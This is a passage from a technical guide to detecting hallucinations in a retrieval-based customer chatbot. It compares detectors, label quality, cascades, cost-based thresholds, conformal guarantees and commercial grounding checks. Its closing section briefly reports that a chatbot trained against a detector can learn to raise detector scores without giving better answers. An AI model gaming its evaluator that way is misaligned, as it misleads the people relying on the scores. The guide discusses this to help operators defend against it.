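Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT's NLI version with three samples, a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on labelled answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with three different prompts: one with instructions only, one with three graded examples, and one improved by an automatic tool. Besides HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, they used Dolly, which has 100 questions with answers from seven models. The table gives the F1 scores. The last row is the F1 from flagging every answer, calculated from the share of hallucinated answers in each test.

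| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, samples from GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT, samples from Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Judge, instructions only | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Judge, three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge, improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |
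| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on HaluEval's prompted errors and much weaker on RAGTruth's natural ones. Part of the gap arises because F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers.

AUROC doesn't depend on that share. The fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.999 on HaluEval, 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. The plain judge scored 0.815 on HaluEval and 0.825 on RAGTruth, so prompted errors were no easier for it to detect. They were easier for the fine-tuned model, which had trained on such errors, and this suggests that it had learned their style. The result fits Marín's suspicion that the instruction to write something false leaves traces in the text.

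On TRIVIA+, the plain judge had the highest F1. It caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, and 40% of its flags were wrong. Its lead is too small to show that it is better, because with only 645 test answers each detector's accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But Chen's team chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model using the test answers, which inflates those two detectors' scores. An operator without labelled data therefore seems to lose little by starting with a plain judge.

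Synthetic errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors inserted into reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 authentic reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified, but it also flagged 22.1% of the sound cases. That would be about 250 reviews, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

Inserted errors aren't always easy to find either. Qiu's team altered facts in Wikipedia passages and similar texts, sometimes subtly, and asked 14 models whether each text contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 84% accurate, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave it would have scored 50%. The models had to rely on memory, so this was a test of factuality, whereas Chen's judge could compare each answer with its source.

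### Why agreement between samples is a poor test of faithfulness

SelfCheckGPT's precision on RAGTruth was 0.209 with samples from GPT-4-mini and 0.213 with samples from Claude. It caught more than 90% of the hallucinated answers, but only by flagging about 80% of all answers. Flagging every answer would have given a precision of 0.18, because 18% of the answers were hallucinated.

The method compares an answer with other answers, not with the document. Two faithful answers to "How do returns work?" may choose different details from the shop's policy, one giving the refund period and the other the rule on opened software. Each then contains a statement that the other lacks, and the NLI version scores such statements unreliably. Samples can also agree on a misreading, as in the returns example.

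Two features of Chen's test probably worsened the results. It used only three samples, and they came from different models than the answers, so some of the disagreement was between models. HaluEval suits the method better because its false answers usually get one short fact wrong, which a capable model's samples will contradict.

Other measures of a model's uncertainty also do poorly when the model answers from a source text. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Three measures based on its token probabilities and internal attention reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.85 by comparing the same answers with the passages.

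### Long sources

Every detector had a lower F1 on TRIVIA+ when the source was long.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, samples from GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| SelfCheckGPT, samples from Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Judge, instructions only | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Judge, three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
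| Judge, improved prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

F1 was between 0.09 and 0.23 lower on the longest sources than on the shortest. Length may not be the only cause, because hallucinations were also rarer with the longest sources, at 27.8% of answers compared with 40.0%. Over the whole test, the plain judge caught 82% of hallucinated answers and flagged 29% of sound ones. If those rates had been the same in both groups, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.73 to 0.64, which is as large as the drop in the table.

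The same calculation explains less than half of the fine-tuned model's drop. The longest 16% of its training examples were left out because they were too long to process, so its weakness on long sources is less surprising. An operator whose chatbot works from long manuals should test the detector on those manuals.

### Results with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, while most of RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Parchiev's team tested newer detectors on RAGTruth in 2026. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores on each of RAGTruth's three tasks.

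| Detector | Answering questions | Summarising news | Describing a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 60.0% | 57.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 43.9% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 71.4% | 71.6% | 91.0% |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 48.9% | 27.5% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini did about as well on questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in Chen's test. It is the small model in its family, so a larger current model might do better. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with only four billion parameters, beat GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks, but Qwen3-4B had been trained on the same kind of answers it was tested on.

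ModernBERT's low scores may be due to how the team trained it. LettuceDetect, which uses the same encoder but was trained on labels for individual tokens, scored more than 20 points higher on questions and on summaries.

Newer probes can also work without the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have a separate "observer" model read the source, question and answer, and train the probe on the observer's hidden states. In all four models they tried, this gave an AUROC at least 0.166 higher than asking the observer for a verdict. The shop could run such an observer itself, whichever model its chatbot uses.

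### When the labels are wrong

Human labelling is slow, so many teams have a language model label their test answers. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this on TRIVIA+ by scoring the same detectors against human labels and against labels from a language-model judge. The judge's labels were right only 74.9% of the time.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
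| SelfCheckGPT, samples from Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Judge, three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge, improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The judge with three examples appeared to improve from 0.692 to 0.929, although its verdicts hadn't changed, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the judge that wrote the labels and each shared mistake counts as a success. Random label errors lower the score. When the team flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the same judge's F1 fell to 0.613, because a correct verdict counts as an error when the label is wrong.

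Human annotators also miss errors. RAGTruth's annotators had marked 86 hallucinated passages in a set of 408 answers, and a later, more thorough review marked 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then relabelled the wider test set. A language model picked out 1,546 answers whose original labels differed from its own, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels showed. The table gives results on the corrected labels. The paper's own detector, also called RT4CHART, checks each claim against sections of the source and then against all of it.

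| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 100% | 16.7% |

On the original labels, LettuceDetect's precision and recall were both close to 80%. If Yu and colleagues used a similar version, some of its apparent false alarms were real errors, and it missed many more errors than the original labels showed. SelfCheckGPT's results are almost the reverse of those in Chen's test, where it flagged most answers. The two teams used different versions, thresholds and labels, so a method's name is a poor guide to how a particular installation will behave.

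Stricter labels can also change which judge scores better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GLM-4.7 inside RT4CHART raised F1 from 0.776 to 0.887 on the 408 thoroughly reviewed answers, but lowered it from 0.845 to 0.795 on the wider set. GLM-4.7 flagged more answers, which improved F1 only where the labels were also stricter.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined how label errors affect rankings. They tested 12 language models and the specialised verifier MiniCheck on 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, each paired with a document. They used four of the models to help find doubtful labels. People reviewed a case when at least one of the four disagreed with its label and gave reasoning that passed three automatic checks.

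Reviewers checked 344 cases and judged 117 labels wrong, 6.7% of the whole collection. They judged another 159 statements, or 9.1%, ambiguous. For example, an article about Manchester United may support a statement about "the Red Devils", but only for a reader who knows the club's nickname. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%. The macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4%.

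The correction may favour language models. People reviewed only cases where a language model disagreed with the label, so any mistake shared by the models and the labels stayed in the data. Yu's review has the same weakness. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, but the remaining language models may make similar judgments. Seo and colleagues also warn that the combined 16% applies to their filtered sample, not to the full benchmarks.

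Their study supports adding examples to a judge's prompt more strongly than Chen's does. Nine examples, three for each possible verdict, improved 11 of the 12 language models, and o1 reached the highest score, 88.7%. Chen's three examples were chosen at random from cases the judge had got wrong, and they made almost no difference.

Labels are least certain when annotators have to mark the exact false words. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers that several people had marked and scored each person against the majority of the others, as if that person were a detector. The average F1 was 0.65 when scored by shared characters and 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly. A detector that highlights "5" where the annotator marked "5 working days" has found the error, but exact matching counts it as a miss.

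### Other languages

Models answer less accurately in languages with little training data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested whether detectors get worse too, using four models and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and about 28% in Bengali. The average AUROC of a classifier that uses the model's hidden states fell much less, from 0.79 to about 0.74.

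A detector can have the same AUROC in two languages and still miss more errors in one of them. If it catches 75% of errors in both English and Bengali, it misses about 6 errors per 100 English answers and 18 per 100 Bengali answers, because the Bengali answers contain three times as many errors.

The classifiers above were trained and tested in the same language. When the researchers trained a similar classifier only on English answers, its average AUROC on capitals fell by about 19% for German and 34% for Urdu. Training on all five languages together removed most of the loss. The comparison is approximate because a program judged whether answers were correct by searching them for the reference answer, and this worked less well outside English.

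Detectors that mark false words can also work across languages if their training data is broad. The two-billion-parameter detector from Kovács and colleagues averaged an overlap of 0.689 with human marks in 14 languages, close to its 0.724 in English. A 32-billion-parameter judge from an earlier study averaged 0.383.

### Unfamiliar material

A detector can score well by recognising the type of task instead of the errors. In RAGTruth, 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It reached an AUROC of 0.71, while published detectors based on the model's internal states scored 0.70 to 0.75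 on the same data.

These detectors also did little better than chance on a new dataset. A simple probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on questions about Wikipedia passages. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

More training data doesn't necessarily solve this. According to Belikova and Rykov, it often makes a detector more accurate on familiar material but harder to transfer to other models, subjects and definitions of hallucination. New data helps more when it covers a skill the detector lacks. MiniCheck scored 59.3% on a benchmark of complex claims, compared with 75.1% for o1 when given examples. Seo's team trained a verifier of similar size to MiniCheck, and adding 25,200 artificial examples that require several steps of reasoning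 to its training data raised its score on that benchmark from 58.5% to 66.0%.

Errors are even harder to detect in records of AI agents at work. Qiu's team inserted errors into the agents' plans, tool use and reading of results. The best of the 14 models tested could tell whether a record contained an error 72% of the time in English and 65% in Chinese.

### Testing a detector on live traffic

A benchmark can help the shop choose which detectors to try, but it can't predict how often their flags will be right, because that also depends on the chatbot's model. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's answers to RAGTruth's questions contained hallucinations, compared with 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's. The detector in the first section caught 75% of errors and flagged 12.5% of sound claims. At those rates, 86% of its flags would be right on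 Llama's answers, compared with 22% on GPT-4's. The shop should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the chatbot's model.

A local test needs a random sample of real answers, including those the detector didn't flag. Two people should label each answer without seeing the detector's verdict, since their disagreements show how clear the definition is. If the shop tunes the threshold, it should use one part of the sample for tuning and measure accuracy on the rest. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) warns that a classifier can recognise wording from a document it has trained on, so it keeps all answers about the same document in the same part. A shop with a single policy can't split its answers this way, but it can retest the detector after rewriting the policy.

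The main results to report are recall, precision and the share of sound answers flagged, separately for each language and type of question. Each is a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers, and a common 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For example, 14.4% of the 139 COVID-19 answers in TRIVIA+ were hallucinated, and the interval runs from 9.5% to 21.2%.

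For recall, *n* is the number of hallucinated answers in the sample, not the size of the whole sample. The table shows the interval if the detector catches 80% of the hallucinated answers, and how many randomly chosen answers staff would have to label to find *n* hallucinated ones.

| Hallucinated answers found | Interval for recall | Answers to label if 5% are hallucinated | If 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|
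| 20 | 58–92% | 400 | 100 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 2,000 | 500 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

About 100 hallucinated answers are enough to tell a recall of 80% from one of 60%. At a 5% hallucination rate, the shop would need to label 2,000 answers to find that many, which is about a week's traffic at 300 questions a day. Seo's annotators took about four minutes per example. At that rate, one person would need about 133 hours, though answers about a three-sentence policy should go faster. Staff could collect 100 errors sooner by writing false answers themselves, but the HaluEval results suggest that recall on such answers can be misleading.

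Precision takes less work to measure, because staff only have to label flagged answers. Suppose the detector flags 900 of the month's 9,000 answers, and staff check a sample of 100 flagged answers and find that 40 contain hallucinations. The estimated precision is 40%, with an interval of 31% to 50%, so the detector has caught about 360 hallucinated answers.

To estimate recall, they must also label a sample of the 8,100 unflagged answers. If they label 400 and find 4 hallucinations, the detector has missed about 81 in total, which gives a recall of 82%. But the confidence interval for 4 out of 400 runs from 0.4% to 2.5%, or about 32 to 206 missed hallucinations. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 92%, even if the count of 360 caught hallucinations is exact. Labelling 1,600 unflagged answers and finding 16 hallucinations would narrow that range to between 73% and 88%.

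## How are the checks combined in a live system?

A live monitor usually needs more than one check, because a single detector raises too many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 300 of them (3%) contain a hallucination. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 240 of the hallucinated answers and 970 of the 9,700 sound ones. Only 240 of its 1,210 flags are correct, a precision of about 20%.

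A second check on the flagged answers can remove most of the false alarms. If it has 90% recall and a 15% false positive rate, it keeps 216 of the correct flags and about 146 of the false ones.

| | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1,210 | 240 | 20% | 80% |
| Both checks | 362 | 216 | 60% | 72% |

Recall falls because the second check wrongly clears 24 hallucinated answers. The 60 that the first check missed never reach the second check, so the first check should have high recall, even if its precision is low.

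*MAM-AI* (2026) used this design to audit 2,989 answers from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A detector called Lynx flagged answers with a precision of 36% to 57%, depending on the version of the assistant. GPT-5 then sorted each flagged answer into one of five categories: contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only the first two counted as hallucinations. This corrected for Lynx's tendency to flag refusals and incomplete answers.

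### Why two checks often make the same mistakes

The 60% figure assumes that the checks err independently: if the first wrongly flags a sound answer, the second is no more likely than usual to do the same. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption by having nine language models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent errors.

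Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Many of the pairs were ambiguous to people too, so judges' errors may be less correlated on clear-cut claims. However, Kohli estimates that the difficulty of the pairs explains only a small part of the shortfall.

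In the example above, if the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms instead of 15%, 485 false alarms would remain and precision would be 31%. *MAM-AI* argues that its audit shares no blind spot with the system it audits because the models come from different families. Kohli's results show that using different families doesn't guarantee this.

Combining checks is safer when they use different evidence. If an entailment model and a judge both receive an outdated returns policy, they will both pass an outdated answer. A search of a legislation database uses other evidence, so it can fail for different reasons. Combining checks that process the same text differently can also help. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words, and a probe that uses the hidden states of a separate model. The averaged score had an AUROC of 0.924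 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone and 0.894 for the probe alone.

### Building a cascade

A *cascade* runs cheap checks on every answer and expensive ones only where they are needed. The shop's could have four steps:

1. Rules check every answer for its format, its length, forbidden phrases, and numbers that the policy doesn't contain.
2. A small entailment model or trained detector compares the answer with the policy, if the policy covers the question.
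3. A program looks up every link, law or other reference, whatever the result of step 2.
4. A judge examines the answers that are still in doubt. If there is no source, the monitor compares repeated samples instead.

Step 1 would flag the 5-day refund period in the example answer, step 2 should flag the store credit, and step 3 would find that the Consumer Returns Act 2019 doesn't exist.

The table gives typical times and costs. Rathmayr and colleagues measured the first two rows on an A100 data-centre chip. The third row is the limit stated in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for a commercial service. The figures for the two judges come from Li and colleagues' tests, described earlier.

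| Check | Time per answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, small and large versions | 0.05 and 0.08 seconds | Operator's own hardware |
| Probe on a separate model | 0.06–0.20 seconds | Operator's own hardware |
| Google's grounding check | Under 0.5 seconds | Google's fee |
| Jev | 0.15 seconds | $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | 1.89 seconds | $12.18 per 1,000 verdicts |
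| Repeated sampling | Several seconds | 5–10 times the cost of the answer |

If GPT-6 Astra judged only the 1,210 answers that a first detector flagged, instead of all 10,000, its cost would fall from about $122 to $15. The average delay would be about 0.3 seconds, although one customer in eight would wait about two seconds. With a judge as cheap as Jev, a cascade saves little money.

The first step can use even less compute. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a score that runs on an ordinary processor and is about 100,000 times faster than methods such as repeated sampling, but its AUROC is about 0.15 lower. The score is weak at detecting reasoning errors, so a cascade that accepted outputs with low scores would let many of those errors through.

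Sending answers to different checks can also reduce accuracy. Cherif designed a router that predicts how risky each answer is. It sends 40% of answers to an entailment model and the rest to methods that need five extra runs of the language model. This takes about 1.7 times less computation than using the best method on every answer, but its estimated AUROC is 0.634 instead of 0.688. The 0.634 is the average of the three methods' own scores, weighted by their share of the answers, so it doesn't show that choosing by risk works better than choosing at random.

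Rathmayr and colleagues tried sending only uncertain answers to a second detector, whose score replaced the first detector's. AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect, but the best achievable F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The two detectors' scores were distributed differently, so no single threshold suited both. Averaging the two scores avoided this problem but requires running both detectors on every answer.

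A cascade can also decide when to look for evidence. In a system from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, the model answers a question and then has to say whether its answer is correct. The confidence score is

confidence = *P*(yes) / [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)]

If the score is low, the system fetches documents, generates a second answer and keeps whichever answer scores higher. On trivia questions, one fine-tuned model got 95% of the benefit of always searching while running searches on only 58% of the questions.

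### Setting a threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed hallucination does compared with a false alarm. If a detector gives a calibrated probability *p* that an answer is hallucinated, the monitor should flag the answer when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs the shop $1 in staff time and a miss costs $20 in compensation, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a miss costs only $2, the threshold rises to 1/3, or about 33%.

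Most detectors' scores aren't calibrated, so the operator should compare thresholds on labelled answers. The table compares them for 10,000 answers with 300 hallucinations and a cost of $1 per false alarm. The detection rates are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Total cost, $20 per miss | Total cost, $2 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | $6,000 | $600 |
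| High | 60% | 3% | $2,691 | $531 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | $2,170 | $1,090 |
| Low | 95% | 40% | $4,180 | $3,910 |

The medium threshold is best when a miss costs $20. When a miss costs $2, the medium threshold is worse than having no monitor, and the high threshold saves only $69 before the cost of running the checks. AWS uses the opposite scale, where a higher score means an answer is better supported, so a higher threshold blocks more answers. AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing financial applications, where errors are less tolerable.

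A threshold chosen on one kind of traffic may fail on another. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test, about 35% of the RAGTruth answers were hallucinated, and their best probe had an F1 of 0.76 at a threshold of 0.5. Its F1 was only 0.40 on answers from the two models with hallucination rates of about 10%. In Cherif's study, thresholds tuned on questions that the models usually got wrong gave an F1 of 0.06 on a set where only 2.5% of answers were wrong, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

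### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods use labelled answers to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit. *CARE* (2026) applies one of them, conformal risk control, to hallucinations in medical summaries. The procedure for a monitor that withholds answers would be as follows:

1. Collect *n* labelled answers and choose a limit α, such as 1%.
2. For each possible threshold λ, count the hallucinated answers that would get through. Call this number *m*(λ). A higher λ must mean a stricter check.
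3. Choose the lowest λ for which [*m*(λ) + 1] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 labelled answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most four hallucinated answers, since (4 + 1)/500 is 1%. The 1 is added in case the next answer is an error, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled answers even if no hallucinated ones get through.

The next answer is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of being both hallucinated and sent to the customer. This 1% limit is an average over all the sets of labelled answers the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by models that describe images, gives a stronger guarantee. It removes claims that score below a threshold and chooses the least strict threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the share of false claims meets the target. The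 selected threshold then keeps the share of false claims within the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

No method can meet a strict limit without withholding some answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (*M* − α)

Here μ is the error rate without a monitor, α is the highest acceptable error rate among the answers shown, and *M* is the largest possible loss on one answer, which is 1 if each answer is simply right or wrong. In the paper's example, a model with a 24% error rate and a 10% limit must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers.

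For the chatbot with 3% hallucinations and a 1% limit, at least 2% of answers must be withheld, and withholding only that many would take a perfect detector. The first check in the opening example withholds 12.1% of answers and leaves an error rate of 0.7%. The two checks together withhold 3.6% and leave an error rate of 0.9%. Both setups meet the limit, but adding the second check lets over 800 more customers in every 10,000 receive their answer.

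All these guarantees assume that the labelled answers and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they could have arrived in any order. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that differently worded questions or a new language model can break this assumption. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) shows how often a guarantee can then fail, using a detector that checks whether a model has drawn a box around the right object in an image. With 400 labelled examples from the same dataset and a 10% limit, one model exceeded the limit in 2.1% of trials. When the researchers set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, with an 8% limit, two models exceeded the limit in 68% and 78% of trials. A third exceeded it in only 2%, so an operator can't tell in advance whether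 a threshold will work on a different dataset.

### Responding to a flag

| Response | What the customer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A standard message | A false alarm withholds a good answer |
| Regenerate | A new answer, after a delay | The new answer may contain the same error |
| Correct or remove the claim | The rest of the answer | The result may be incomplete or still wrong |
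| Warn | The original answer with a note | The error still reaches the customer |
| Send to a person | A checked answer, later | Staff time |

Blocking requires a precise detector, because at 20% precision four out of five blocked answers would have been fine. A mistaken warning does less harm, but customers may learn to ignore warnings that appear on one answer in eight and are usually wrong.

Regeneration works best when errors vary between samples. The monitor has to check each new answer too, and every retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose the chatbot gets a question wrong nine times out of ten, and the detector has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If the system regenerates until an answer passes, that answer will be wrong two times out of three. Limiting the system to one or two attempts before it gives a different response reduces this risk. The system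 can also fetch more evidence before it tries again.

Removing the three bad claims from the shop's answer would leave "You have 30 days from delivery to return an item", which is correct but omits the rule about opened software. Correcting a claim instead of removing it can preserve more of the answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a feature that rewrites unsupported text to match the source. In one example, a chatbot tells a customer that the current interest rate is 5%, but the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%", which matches the source's number but omits its date. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft acknowledged when it announced the feature that correction improves agreement with the source documents but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

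Human review is practical only if there are few flags. At 300 answers a day, the shop's staff would have 36 flags to review with the first check alone and 11 with both checks together. At four minutes per flag, the pace of Seo and colleagues' annotators, the review would take about 2.4 hours a day with the first check alone and 45 minutes with both.

The shop can respond differently to each claim. It could replace a wrong refund period with the one in its policy and delete any mention of a law that isn't in the official database. It could send questions about store credit to staff, since the policy doesn't settle them.

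### Three commercial services

Microsoft, AWS and Google each sell a check that compares an answer with source texts. The limits below for Microsoft's check come from the company's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which lists the check as a preview.

| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Up to 55,000 characters | Up to 100,000 characters | Up to 200 texts of 10,000 characters |
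| Answer | Up to 7,500 characters, a limit that also covers the question | Up to 5,000 characters | Up to 4,096 words and full stops |
| Question | At least 3 words | Required, up to 1,000 characters | Not required |
| Result | Grounded or ungrounded | Grounding score and relevance score | Support score from 0 to 1, with citations |

Microsoft's service has a fast mode that returns only the verdict and a slower one that explains which passages are unsupported and why. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live use and the slower one for development. The operator chooses a medical or general setting and specifies whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. The service officially supports only English and handles up to 50 requests a second.

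AWS combines all the sources in a request and evaluates them together. The operator sets thresholds from 0 to 0.99 for the two scores and chooses whether a low score blocks the answer or is only reported. By starting with reporting, the operator can test the check on live traffic before it blocks any answers. AWS recommends starting at 0.7 for conversational answers in its Standard tier. Long answers pass the relevance check more easily because one relevant section makes the whole answer count as relevant.

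Google Cloud treats each sentence as a claim and skips sentences such as "Here is what I found". A claim counts as supported only if the sources support all of it. In one example, the sources name Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*. An answer that correctly names the director but adds "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" scores 0.54, compared with 0.99 for an answer with two correct sentences.

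The support score is roughly the share of claims with support, so the shop's answer should score about 0.25. A long answer can score well despite one bad sentence, so an operator who wants to catch single errors should turn on the optional score for each claim. The citations also need checking. In another of Google's examples, the claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997 cites a passage that doesn't give the year, although a different passage does. This may be a mistake in the manual.

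The manuals for these services don't report precision or recall, so a buyer has to measure both and should also test the stated limits. On Microsoft's support forum, J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported that the Azure check correctly flagged a text of 750 characters but found nothing wrong with one of 751, although the documented limit was 7,500. This is one user's report about an old version, but such a fault would be hard to notice because every long answer would appear to pass. Sending the service a few known bad answers of different lengths every day would reveal it.

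These checks can be cheap. According to Turbo360, a company that sells cost-management software, Microsoft charges $0.38 per 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters. If the shop's short policy, question and answer together count as one record, 10,000 checks would cost $3.80.

### Keeping the monitor accurate

A change to any part of the system can make the monitor less accurate. A new chatbot model changes how often errors occur and what they look like. It also makes any probe that relies on the old model's hidden states useless. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this by having their probe read the hidden states of a separate model, and its AUROC changed by no more than about 0.02 on answers from a model missing from its training data. But when they accidentally loaded the separate model at a different numerical precision than in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

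Commercial services change too. Microsoft retires a preview version 90 days after releasing the next one. AWS warns that its two guardrail tiers can score the same answer differently, and that updating a guardrail without specifying the tier resets it to the Classic tier. A routine edit could therefore change which answers the monitor blocks. Operators should record the version and settings used for each verdict, and test the monitor on a fixed set of labelled answers after each change.

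Traffic can also change while the software stays the same. The flag rate is a weak sign of a rise in hallucinations because most flags are false alarms. If the hallucination rate in the opening example doubled from 3% to 6%, the first check's flag rate would rise only from 12.1% to 14.2%. The shop would see 43 flags a day instead of 36, a difference that could easily be chance on any one day but would stand out over a week or two. Regularly repeating the test on labelled live answers is more reliable. The shop should also repeat the test when it starts selling a new kind of product, and then reset the threshold.

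A detector can become less useful when developers use its score to improve the chatbot, because the chatbot may learn to produce answers that score better without being equally more accurate. Choosing among finished answers by score can have a similar effect. When Gao and colleagues selected answers by citation score, the automatic score rose almost twice as much as the human one.

Training for other goals can also weaken a signal. Xie and colleagues trained the same small model in three ways and measured how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers. The average AUROC was 0.879 after training on example answers, 0.809 after reinforcement learning and 0.785 after training on preferences. The original model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, gave mostly very high or very low scores. Raising its confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions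 that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%. For the model trained on examples, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

Developers who train a chatbot against a detector should keep a second detector and a set of human-labelled answers out of training and answer selection. If the first detector's scores improve but the human labels don't, the chatbot has learned to raise its detector scores without giving better answers.
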